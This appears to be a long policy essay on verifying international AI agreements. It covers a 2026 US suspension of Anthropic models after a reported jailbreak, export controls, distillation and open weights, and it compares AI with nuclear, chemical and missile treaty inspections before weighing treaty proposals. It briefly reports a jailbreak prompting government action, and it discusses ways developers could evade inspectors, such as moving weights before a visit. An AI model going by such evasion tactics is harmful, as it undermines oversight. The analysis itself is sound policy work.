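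Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". Benjamin Haddad, France's Europe minister, argued that Europe couldn't remain a market for technology designed and controlled elsewhere. The British government was more restrained. A minister told the Lords that the government was in touch with Washington but that American export decisions were not for her to discuss. In July a House of Commons committee warned that British scientists could lose key technologies "at a whim", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026).

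Researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* disagreed about how Europe should respond. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to build and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe couldn't compete with Mythos or Fable and should secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by trade threats. Röttger's plan would depend mostly on the trade threats, because a contract alone would not have helped in June, when Anthropic had to cut off paying customers to obey the order.

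#### The terms of return

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of organisations, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. He said that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

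Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Mythos returned first to a group of American organisations, while Anthropic and the government continued to discuss access for other partners, including foreign ones. Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

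Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company made four commitments to the US government:

1. For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, officials get expanded early access to the models and their safeguards.
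2. Anthropic will promptly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
3. It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
4. It will work toward a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing across the industry.

The US government restricted use access and received promises of more inspection access. That announcement included no comparable promises for the allies whose defenders had lost access to the model.

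The episode also showed that nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak must be before a government steps in. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if weaker models could do the same. An international agreement would need a scale like this, because otherwise one government could ban a model over a flaw that another considers trivial.

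### Chips and remote computing

The US government also limits who can train and run their own models. The Commerce Department's November 2026 restrictions on China cover advanced chips that Chinese companies rent abroad as well as those they buy.

A developer in Shanghai can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre, send its data there, train a model and download the weights. A rule that applies only to chip shipments would not cover this, because no chip crosses the Chinese border.

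A restriction on renting is harder to enforce than one on shipping because the data centre's owner has to know who its customer really is, even if the contract names a subsidiary in Singapore or a reseller. The owner may also need to notice when several small customers are working on one large job.

An inspector would need much the same facts to find undeclared training runs, so export controls again give Beijing a reason to resist sharing them. Chinese developers may also move more of their training to domestic data centres, which would be harder for outsiders to monitor.

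### Copying a model through its outputs

A developer can use distillation to obtain some of a model's abilities without its weights. The developer sends the model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The copy is usually less capable and may not inherit the original's safeguards.

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they operate. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* lists Anthropic's reasons as including distillation, military use and the risk that governments would force companies to share data. An executive estimated that the ban would cost up to a few hundred million dollars in revenue. Anthropic later accused Moonshot of passing its users' queries on to Claude despite the ban.

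Such accusations are hard for outsiders to judge, because a question about tax law looks the same whether a customer wants the answer or a rival wants to train a model on it. A suspicious pattern may be visible only in the company's logs. The developers' complaint is also a little awkward, because they trained their own models on a great deal of text without the writers' permission.

A thorough evaluator asks a model thousands of difficult questions and keeps the answers, which is also how someone would copy the model through distillation. A developer could cite this risk to limit a foreign institute's testing, either sincerely or as an excuse. An agreement could cap the number of questions and forbid anyone to train on the answers, but compliance with the training ban would itself need checking.

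### Open weights

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, they can use it without an agreement with its developer or a licence from the US government. If Fable's weights had been public in June, a hospital that already had a copy could have kept using the model despite Lutnick's letter.

Open weights let any government test a model, and anyone who doubts a published result can repeat the test on an identical copy. The developer can't see the testers' questions or cut off their access partway through, a guarantee AISI did not have with Mythos 5.1.

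The drawback of open weights is that it's very hard to limit what people do with a model they have downloaded. Fable's classifiers run on Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. A person who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can leave out the classifiers and keep no records. Governments could still restrict large supplies of chips, which would limit how many copies someone can run at once, but this would do little to stop a criminal who needs only one copy.

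Developers also control access to open-weight models until they publish the weights. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned after the June suspension that nobody should count on commercial companies to keep releasing open weights. In the Lords, Lionel Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, argued that Britain shouldn't rely on Chinese open models either. He wanted Britain to train its own, which he thought would cost millions of pounds instead of billions. The minister offered to look into the proposal, though the government's general approach was to build strength in areas such as AI hardware.

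A government that wants to find dangerous capabilities in time needs access to a model before it is published, even if the developer plans to let anyone download it, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. The government can get this access by agreement or by law.

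## How do the proposals compare with existing treaty verification?

Many proposals for AI borrow from arms control treaties, which have let rivals check on each other for decades. A developer's consent or a domestic law can give a government access to a model, but neither would let China check on the United States. Arms control treaties differ in what inspectors count, how much notice they give, what the host may hide from them, and what happens if the host refuses.

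### Nuclear material

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their nuclear material. Under these checks, called safeguards, a state declares what it has, and inspectors count and measure it to see whether any is missing.

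The IAEA worries most about losses of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. This is the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded", as quoted in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. It allows for waste during manufacture, so it isn't the minimum that a bomb needs to explode. The IAEA glossary puts it at 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in the low-enriched uranium that most nuclear power plants use.

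The glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts: 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in used fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors have to check materials more often if a state could convert them quickly.

Bookkeeping can't reveal a plant that a state never declared. States can therefore sign an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit other places to look for undeclared material or resolve inconsistencies. Inspectors usually give at least 24 hours' notice, but as little as two hours if they are already inspecting the same site, according to the James Martin Center's *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021). The protocol is optional, and Russia's Mission to the United Nations insists that it stay "entirely voluntary". In mid-2025, 47 states had not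 yet brought one into force, the IAEA reported, and three non-nuclear members of the NPT lacked even a basic safeguards agreement.

The IAEA's verification system is still far larger than anything that exists for AI. The IAEA (2025) reported over 3,000 field verification activities at more than 1,300 facilities.

The five nuclear-weapon states decide which of their facilities to offer for IAEA inspection. For 2024, the IAEA could conclude only that nuclear material in "selected facilities" in these countries had stayed in peaceful use or had been withdrawn from safeguards as the state's agreement allows. If an AI agency had the same powers, it could search Kenya thoroughly for undeclared chips but could enter an American or Chinese developer's data centre only if that country's government offered it for inspection. Anyone who proposes an "IAEA for AI" should explain whether they also want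 some states to choose which of their facilities can be inspected.

#### When Iran refused

Iran shows what can happen after a state turns inspectors away. According to the United States, Iran had more than 400 kg of highly enriched uranium by June 2025. At 60% enrichment, that would contain about 240 kg of uranium-235, more than nine significant quantities. Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Inspectors left the country, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA (Hiroshima Prefecture, 2026).

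Britain, France and Germany offered to delay the return of UN sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, allowed an investigation of its enriched uranium and talked to the United States. They were not satisfied with Iran's response, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to prevent this, because the 2015 nuclear deal required a new Security Council decision to keep the sanctions suspended, and only four of the 15 members voted for one.

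The sanctions did not restore full access. In November the IAEA (2025) said that its inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but that it needed more engagement from Iran to resume full inspections. In its *U.S. Statement* to the agency's board, the U.S. government complained that Iran had also failed for more than five months to report on its uranium. A voting rule can be designed to guarantee a penalty, but the penalty may not secure access for inspectors. The bombing also gave Iran an argument for keeping inspectors out, since it was under inspection when it was attacked.

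### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is in some ways a closer match for AI because it covers a large private industry that handles dangerous materials for ordinary reasons. Its members declare their plants each year to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends inspectors to check the declarations. Most declared industrial sites are eligible for a visit, according to guidance from DESNZ, the British department responsible. The American Chemical Society counts over 5,500 inspections between April 1997 and June 2014, and says inspectors have visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 declared industrial sites. It describes routine inspections as cooperative.

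For anything more suspicious, the convention allows a challenge inspection, which one member can demand at any place under another member's control. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* and the more detailed *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* set out the procedure:

1. The state making the request tells the OPCW where the site is, which rule it suspects the other state of breaking, and why.
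2. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. This takes three-quarters of all its members, and neither of the two states concerned can take part in the decision.
3. The OPCW notifies the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. Nobody from either state may be on the team.
4. If the host objects to the boundary of the site, the two sides negotiate, for up to 72 hours once the team is there. Meanwhile inspectors monitor vehicles leaving the site.
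5. The host must let the team in no later than 108 hours after it lands.
6. The team reports what it found and how far the host cooperated, and all members receive the report.

The second step matters because inspections go ahead by default. A government with a few allies on the Council can't block one, whereas a single veto would be enough at the UN Security Council.

Inside the site, the host state can use managed access, which allows it to put away sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to checking whether certain chemicals are present. It may also ask inspectors to choose some of the buildings at random rather than visit them all. Suppose a company has a secret process for making paint in the building next to a suspected nerve-agent laboratory. The company could cover the paint machinery, but the host state would have to make every reasonable effort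 to show by other means that the machinery had nothing to do with weapons, perhaps by lifting part of the cover or letting inspectors look in from the doorway.

The convention gives the host no right to refuse a challenge inspection altogether. If a state did refuse, the Executive Council could recommend measures to the conference of all members, and members can take grave cases to the UN Security Council or General Assembly. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that the OPCW has usually handled lesser failures with steps such as informal clarification and technical help.

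By 2021, 24 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, no state had requested a challenge inspection. In the convention's first years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations without requesting one. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that the US-led coalition should have requested one in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites after the chemical attack in Douma.

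States probably have several reasons for not requesting inspections. The request must include the information behind the suspicion, which could expose a spy or a satellite's abilities. If inspectors found nothing, the accused state would look innocent and might demand an inspection in return. The Council can also consider making a state that abuses the procedure pay some of the costs.

The threat of an inspection may still have deterred some cheating, though nobody can measure how much. For AI, it would be unwise to rely mainly on inspections that governments may be afraid to request. Routine visits are more likely to happen because they don't require an accusation.

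### Biology

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without a verification body. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspect or an ally may have a veto. Negotiators spent six years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would do little to catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk.

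War on the Rocks attributes the failure partly to ordinary politics, including disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls. It also cites work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on why some technologies are harder to inspect than others. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian use, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon and may stand in a factory full of valuable processes unrelated to weapons. To rule out a weapon, inspectors have to see much of the factory's legitimate business.

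All three of those disputes have already arisen over AI. Developers want to protect their training methods, armed forces want models for cyber defence, and China objects to export controls. Large data centres are easier to find than fermenters, but their uses are at least as hard to tell apart.

### American and Russian missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, without an international agency. The treaty abolished their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Each side could station inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for up to 13 years. The Americans lived next to a plant in Votkinsk, and the Soviets next to a privately owned one in Magna, Utah. Inspectors could check anything leaving the gate that was big enough to contain a banned missile, but they had no right to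 roam the factory floor.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Every missile had its own identification number, and the two countries exchanged data on their forces twice a year. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year, with 32 hours' notice. At a missile base, the host declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. The host could cover the warheads so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

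Inspectors could apply the same idea to AI by recomputing randomly chosen parts of a declared training run. The developer wouldn't know in advance which parts they would pick, so a false declaration would be risky even if inspectors checked only a small fraction of the run.

Neither treaty is still in force. The INF inspections finished on schedule in 2001, and the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile, which Russia denied. New START inspections stopped in 2020 during the Covid-19 pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022, partly because of the sanctions that followed its invasion of Ukraine, and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. According to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, the treaty was due to expire on 4 February 2026, and its text allowed no further extension.

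A dispute over an unrelated issue can end inspections that were working. If the United States and China inspected each other's data centres, a crisis over Taiwan might stop the visits even if both countries had kept every rule about AI. Both sides would then lose the information the inspections provided when they were most likely to suspect each other.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the Americans and Soviets were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. According to War on the Rocks, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year and the Americans asked for seven. Each government based its number on a political judgment about how much uncertainty it could accept, not on seismology. The visits could reassure one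 side but also help it spy on the other.

They also disagreed about inspection procedures and wording, so compromising on five might not have saved the deal. The treaty they signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground, and both countries kept testing underground for decades.

AI negotiators could make a similar compromise by limiting only the training runs they can detect from outside. This would be much better than nothing if the biggest runs were also the most dangerous. But developers would have a reason to move their work to whatever the agreement didn't cover, such as many small data centres.

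States adopted a complete nuclear test ban in 1996. The Lowy Institute recounts that the negotiations required consensus, which let one state block the text, so Australia took it directly to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly adopted the treaty but could not make states ratify it. The treaty still isn't in force because all 44 named states must ratify it first, and the United States and China have signed but not ratified.

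The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not yet in force, but its network of around 300 monitoring stations already operates. The stations detect vibrations in the ground, sea and air, and collect traces of radioactive material. The treaty also provides for on-site inspections once it is in force, and 30 of the 51 members of its council would have to approve each one. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless council members stop it.

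Monitors rarely need to enter secret facilities to detect an explosion, because seismic stations in other countries can record it. A training run produces no comparable signal. A detailed record of a data centre's electricity use has to come from the site or the power company, so AI monitors would need the host country's help much sooner.

### The regimes side by side

| Regime | What is counted | Who inspects, and on what notice | Protection for secrets | After a refusal | Nearest AI equivalent |
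|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Plutonium, uranium and thorium | IAEA; 24 hours, or two on a site already under inspection, where an Additional Protocol applies | Nuclear-weapon states choose which sites to offer | IAEA board, then Security Council | A register of chips, with a limit on training |
| Chemical, routine | Declared chemicals and plants | OPCW; notice varies with the type of plant | Inspectors check only the declaration | Executive Council | Regular audits of declared developers |
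| Chemical, challenge | Evidence of a suspected breach | OPCW; 12 hours before landing, then up to 108 hours before entry | Managed access | Executive Council, conference of members, then the UN | A visit to a suspected secret data centre |
| Biological | Nothing | Nobody | Not needed | Complaint to the Security Council | A pledge without outside checks |
| INF and New START | Missiles, launchers and warheads | The other party; 32 hours under New START | Covers on warheads; checks at the factory gate | Joint commission, then possible collapse | The US and China checking each other's declared training runs |
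| Complete test ban | Nuclear explosions | Sensors, continuously; inspectors only once the treaty is in force | Most sensors are far from secret sites | Council of members, once in force | Satellites and power monitoring |

### How the United States has behaved as the inspected party

The United States has let inspectors from its main rival, the Soviet Union and later Russia, into missile bases and up to the gate of a private factory. That undermines any claim that foreign inspections are incompatible with American sovereignty. But the access was reciprocal, and the United States has been much warier of international inspectors.

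In 1998 the U.S. Congress passed a law to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, and used it to restrict inspections:

- No sample collected in the United States may go to a laboratory abroad.
- Inspectors may not see research data, patent data or prices, unless the convention requires it.
- The government must first seek the owner's consent, and may need a warrant if the owner refuses.
- An FBI agent accompanies every team, but officials from the environmental and workplace safety agencies may not.
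- The president can object to an individual inspector, and no court can review the objection.

Some of these restrictions are compatible with the convention, which recognises that a host may have constitutional limits on searches. Keeping environmental officials away from inspections is also sensible, because a plant manager will be more open if a visit about nerve agents can't lead to a fine over waste water. The hardest provision to defend is the "National security exception" in the U.S. Code, which lets the president deny a request to inspect a facility.

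The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that the convention's supporters thought blocking a challenge inspection would violate one of the convention's basic premises. They feared that other countries would adopt similar rules for blocking inspections, which would weaken the convention. The United States would find it hard to object to Iran's leaders turning inspectors away on grounds of national security if an American president may do the same.

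The United States asks for more access when it is the one demanding inspections. According to Hiroshima Prefecture's report, Rubio said in May 2025 that Iran must open all its facilities, including military ones, and let Americans take part in the inspections. American officials could argue that Iran had given them particular reasons for suspicion, but Chinese negotiators would surely bring up the 1998 law if the United States asked to see a military data centre in Guizhou.

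An AI treaty would probably go through the same process. Congress would write a law to apply it, and developers would lobby for exemptions, especially for research data. Exempting research data does limited damage to verification at a chemical plant, because inspectors can analyse what is in the tanks. At a frontier AI developer, that data could include the only record of an undeclared training run.

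### How China has behaved

China's record is largely self-reported, in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). China joined the IAEA in 1984, signed a safeguards agreement in 1988, and in 2002 became the first nuclear-weapon state to bring an Additional Protocol into force. It has offered 30 nuclear facilities for safeguards, including an enrichment plant. It has taken on 11 monitoring stations and a laboratory for the test ban treaty's monitoring network, and says it has been the second-largest contributor to that treaty's budget since 2020.

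China lets foreign experts into sensitive sites, but it chose the 30 facilities itself, and the safeguards don't cover its weapons. The ministry says nuclear transparency should be voluntary and fit each country's circumstances. It also says it is unfair to ask China to join disarmament talks with the United States and Russia, whose arsenals are far larger. Its position on AI is similar, in that it wants to proceed gradually and respect differences between countries.

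Two passages in the ministry's report could help AI negotiators. China opposes a single verification template for all nuclear disarmament treaties and wants measures designed for each one. This suggests it would respond better to a detailed plan for checking one rule than to a general inspectorate. China also supports an "internationally and effectively verifiable" ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, one that doesn't discriminate between states. It therefore accepts, at least in principle, that a treaty could bring inspectors to sites that matter for its weapons programme, provided its rivals have to admit them too.

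Given their habits, the two countries would tend toward an AI agreement that relies on inspections of sites that each side had selected. These inspections would give inspectors useful practice and could reveal mistakes by honest developers, but they would provide almost no evidence about a site that either government wanted to hide.

### Chips are a little like plutonium

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to limit the scale of AI training. Inspectors would track chips much as the IAEA tracks uranium, which probably makes this proposal the closest AI equivalent of nuclear material accounting.

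Chips are easier to account for than some nuclear material because they are separate items. The IAEA glossary distinguishes between items, such as a fuel assembly that inspectors can identify individually, and bulk material, such as powder or liquid. At a plant that handles tonnes of powder, small measurement errors can add up to a worrying amount of material. Each chip could have its own number, as the missiles did under New START.

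But turning plutonium metal into bomb parts takes about a week, while a data centre's owner could switch its chips from legal work, such as weather forecasting, to training a banned model within minutes. A long training run still gives inspectors some time. In the earlier worked example, 32,000 chips needed 90 days to reach the limit, so monthly checks might catch the run before it finished, but they probably wouldn't if the owner used ten times as many chips.

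The significant quantity of plutonium also rests on physics, which doesn't change. The AI equivalent would shrink as researchers found more efficient ways to train models. If the compute needed for a given capability halved each year, a capability that took 32,000 chips when a treaty was signed would take 4,000 three years later. Inspectors would then have to find sites an eighth of the size, and many more companies would own one.

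### Copied weights leave no gap in the accounts

Nuclear material accounting works because theft leaves a shortfall. If someone steals 8 kg of plutonium, the store is 8 kg short. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector couldn't detect it by counting files.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection procedures would also work badly for AI models. A host gets 12 hours' notice before the team lands and up to 108 hours more before it enters, so it could have five days to prepare. A chemical plant is difficult to clean in that time because traces remain in pipes and soil, but a developer could send the weights elsewhere and erase the local copy in an afternoon. The convention lets inspectors monitor vehicles at the exits but exempts people leaving the site from inspection, so an engineer could carry the weights out on a few storage drives.

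Biology is a better comparison, because someone who keeps one vial of a pathogen can grow more, just as someone who keeps one copy of a model's weights can make more. Counting existing stocks therefore gives little assurance in either case. AI inspectors would do better to monitor the chips that create the weights or run many copies of them, and to require logs that a developer can't secretly alter before a visit.

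### Private secrets and fast change

Thousands of private sites are already subject to inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and British chemical companies consulted intensively with their government before the convention took effect. Separating what inspectors need to see from what they shouldn't is a harder problem than private ownership. Covering a machine or logging off a computer works if the secret is unrelated to the suspected violation. At a frontier AI developer, the training code may be both the company's most valuable secret and the evidence inspectors need.

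A War on the Rocks article proposes a standard it calls "filterability", under which the inspected party should be able to verify what monitors collected, kept and passed on, without having to trust a promise to ignore the rest. The article concedes that nobody knows whether this is possible against a hostile state.

Its main argument is that solving one problem can make another worse. Better analysis helps inspectors detect a banned run, but it also lets them infer more from harmless records, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. The host then shares less, which leaves more doubt, and politicians on the other side use that doubt to demand more inspections. The same dispute arose in 1963, but here it gets worse as the technology improves.

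Old records also become more revealing as AI models improve. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids inspectors to keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. But power readings that looked harmless in 2027 might allow someone with a better model in 2030 to infer a great deal about how the developer worked. An agreement could require both sides to delete such data after a fixed period, though each would have to trust that the other had not kept a copy.

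AI also changes quickly, so a treaty that named particular tests or chip counts would probably be out of date before it took effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997, more than four years later. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four years before the Security Council's meeting in September 2026.

Existing treaties offer a partial solution, because members can update technical lists without renegotiating the whole treaty. After the 2018 Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took about 20 months to agree to add Novichok agents to the list of controlled chemicals. That was quick by diplomatic standards, but an AI agreement would have to revise its limits faster, and routinely rather than in response to an attack.

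### Peaceful technology in return for inspection

The NPT survived partly because non-nuclear states benefited from it. They agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections, and in return the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and promised them help with it. The nuclear-weapon states also promised to pursue disarmament. A similar bargain looks attractive for AI because many developing countries want access to the technology. Altman's proposed forum for countries that "follow the rules" comes close to such a bargain.

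The bargain would suit countries that buy AI or host chips for others. Kenya, for example, could declare its large data centres and let inspectors check them in return for reliable use of a frontier model in its hospitals. Kenya would give up little, and the other parties would have one less country to worry about. The United Arab Emirates would have more to offer because of the large data-centre campus planned for Abu Dhabi.

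Offering model access in exchange for inspections would work much less well for the developers that cause the most concern. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons receive both the technology and the inspectors. With frontier AI, the main suppliers, the United States and China, also need the most inspection. Offering them access to models they already have would give them no reason to accept it. Their incentive would have to be the chance to inspect each other's data centres, so INF and New START are the better guide for that part of an agreement.

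The bargain also depends on peaceful technology being reasonably safe to share. A power plant's fuel would need months of further processing before anyone could use it in a weapon. A frontier model needs no such processing, because one that finds flaws in a hospital's network for its defenders can find the same flaws for an attacker. Suppliers could reduce the danger by keeping the weights and selling access through an interface, which would let them monitor for misuse and cut off customers.

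A country can lose access to an AI model much faster than its reactors run out of fuel. A reactor can run for a year or more on the fuel already inside it, so a government that loses its supplier has time to find another. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, users lost access within hours. Countries that accept inspections in exchange for access would therefore want a guarantee that no single government can cut it off, and probably some models they can run themselves.

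In 2025, before the bombing, Iran suggested another way to combine access and inspection. It proposed a joint project with Arab countries to enrich uranium to the low level that power plants need. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would help pay for the project and gain access to the technology, and their involvement was expected to make Iran's work more transparent. A jointly owned data centre could do something similar for AI, because partners who work there every day will notice more than inspectors who visit twice a year. The partners would also learn more of the data centre's secrets, so a country with a large lead in AI would be reluctant to join.

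China is likely to demand access to peaceful technology as its side of the bargain. Its foreign ministry argues that non-proliferation must not become a "decoupling" tool, and China sponsored General Assembly resolutions in 2021 and 2024 that defend every state's right to exchange technology for peaceful purposes. Beijing could use the same argument to demand looser chip controls in return for inspections. Washington would then have to decide whether to sell China the chips in exchange for being able to count them.

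## Could any design satisfy the states that object?

Researchers outside government have designed several agreements that would let the United States and China check on each other's frontier AI. Even a design that works technically will fail if a country it depends on refuses to sign, so it makes sense to judge the designs by what governments have objected to or asked for, as well as by whether the checks would work.

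### Four tests

1. Authority: no global body may give orders to a country's developers. American officials have insisted on this at the UN and at summits in New Delhi and Shenzhen.
2. Disclosure: no check may reveal information that erodes a country's lead. Trump gave this as his reason for not opening up American systems to China.
3. Equality: every party takes on the same duties. China asks for reciprocity and opposes rules that other countries impose on it.
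4. Benefit: states without a frontier developer gain something. BRICS and many African governments ask for computing power, data and skills.

The disclosure and equality tests are compatible in principle. A rule can bind both countries equally while inspectors learn very little, and the United States would then keep whatever lead it had when it signed. But Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Formally equal duties may therefore not be enough for Beijing. He thinks Washington must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal.

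Some governments would not insist on the authority test. At the General Assembly in September, Türkiye proposed a UN convention and Singapore a framework convention, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*. But neither convention would achieve much unless the two countries where most frontier developers are based joined it.

### A ban on larger training runs

Scher and colleagues have written the full text of a model treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition, govern it through an Executive Council that could later admit others, and try to bring in every other country. The main rule depends on the size of a training run:

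- Above 10^24 operations, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer needs the coalition's approval and accepts monitoring.
- Below 10^22, anyone may train freely.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the treaty would prohibit training an equivalent from scratch. People could still use existing models.

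The treaty would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the utilisation in the earlier worked example, they would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations. But the compute needed for a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a training run of 10^24 operations five years from now would produce a model as capable as one trained with about 2.4 × 10^26 operations today. The treaty would therefore also restrict research that leads toward superintelligence or makes cheating easier. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. They propose checking on these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

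Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to monitored chips. *Article VII* of a related draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would vary the checks depending on how sensitive a site is for national security. If that meant lighter checks at military data centres, countries would get the least information about the sites that worry them most.

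After a breach, coalition members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to other ways of disrupting the work. They could do the same to a country that had never joined.

The proposal would probably fail the authority test, because coalition officials would decide whether a company in California could train even a fairly small model. The United States would have a seat on the Council, but Trump has said he opposes "anything to control or stifle" AI. The proposal also fails the disclosure test. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would give up the American lead and might leak sensitive information, but they think racing toward superintelligence is worse.

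The size limits are the same for everyone, but two countries would govern at first and the rest would follow. China might also object that American companies would keep their better existing models. Other countries would keep today's AI, and the coalition might offer them security and infrastructure for permitted uses.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist. They suggest building up to it in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency.

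### Plan A: letting others catch up

Plan A is a year-by-year scenario from the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, decisive action by Washington and Beijing delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Plan A's main element is a joint American and Chinese system for regulating AI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to the scenario. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, a short summary of that post, says the two countries would track 98.5% of chips at audited "whitesites". The technology to verify this would take one or two years to develop, and the plan assumes it would be about ten years before someone could assemble enough computing power undetected.

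Tracking 98.5% of chips could still leave many untracked. If the world had 20 million chips like those in the worked example, 300,000 would be untracked, and 32,000 were enough in that example to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days. Untracked chips are much less dangerous while scattered, though, because one owner would still have to gather them, power them and hide the site.

No government could secretly link enough ordinary phones and computers to avoid using AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that one frontier model would need 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world.

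Plan A in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* removes many secrets by making all AI research public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. Publishing the research makes untracked chips more dangerous, because anyone who had them could use the latest methods.

The scenario relies on "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with breaches. The name echoes the Cold War idea that neither side would attack if both were certain to be destroyed. Each country would presumably be able to destroy the other's data centres if the deal collapsed. That might deter cheating, but a false alarm could do great damage.

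The scenario does better than most designs on equality, because China would not have to stay in second place, and on benefit, because companies in other countries could reach the frontier. It does worst on disclosure, since the leading country would give its research to everyone. The joint regulator would face the same American objection as the coalition in the model treaty.

Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares parts of the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo replied that the group aimed for careful analysis, not persuasion, and that he hoped others would turn it into something more compelling. This is fair, but the plan needs two governments' consent, so someone will eventually have to persuade them.

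### Preparing before there is a deal

The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends 23 measures, most of them for American agencies, instead of a treaty. It is mainly concerned that AI may soon automate AI research, causing models to improve faster than governments can respond.

Under IFP's rule, officials would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are dangerous, and set thresholds. If research crossed a threshold, companies would have incentives to move people and chips into making AI safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. The rule would not impose a general cap on training, and AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

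China would take part through its existing dialogue with the United States. IFP wants the two governments to use that dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the dialogue has no enforcement or verification mechanism.

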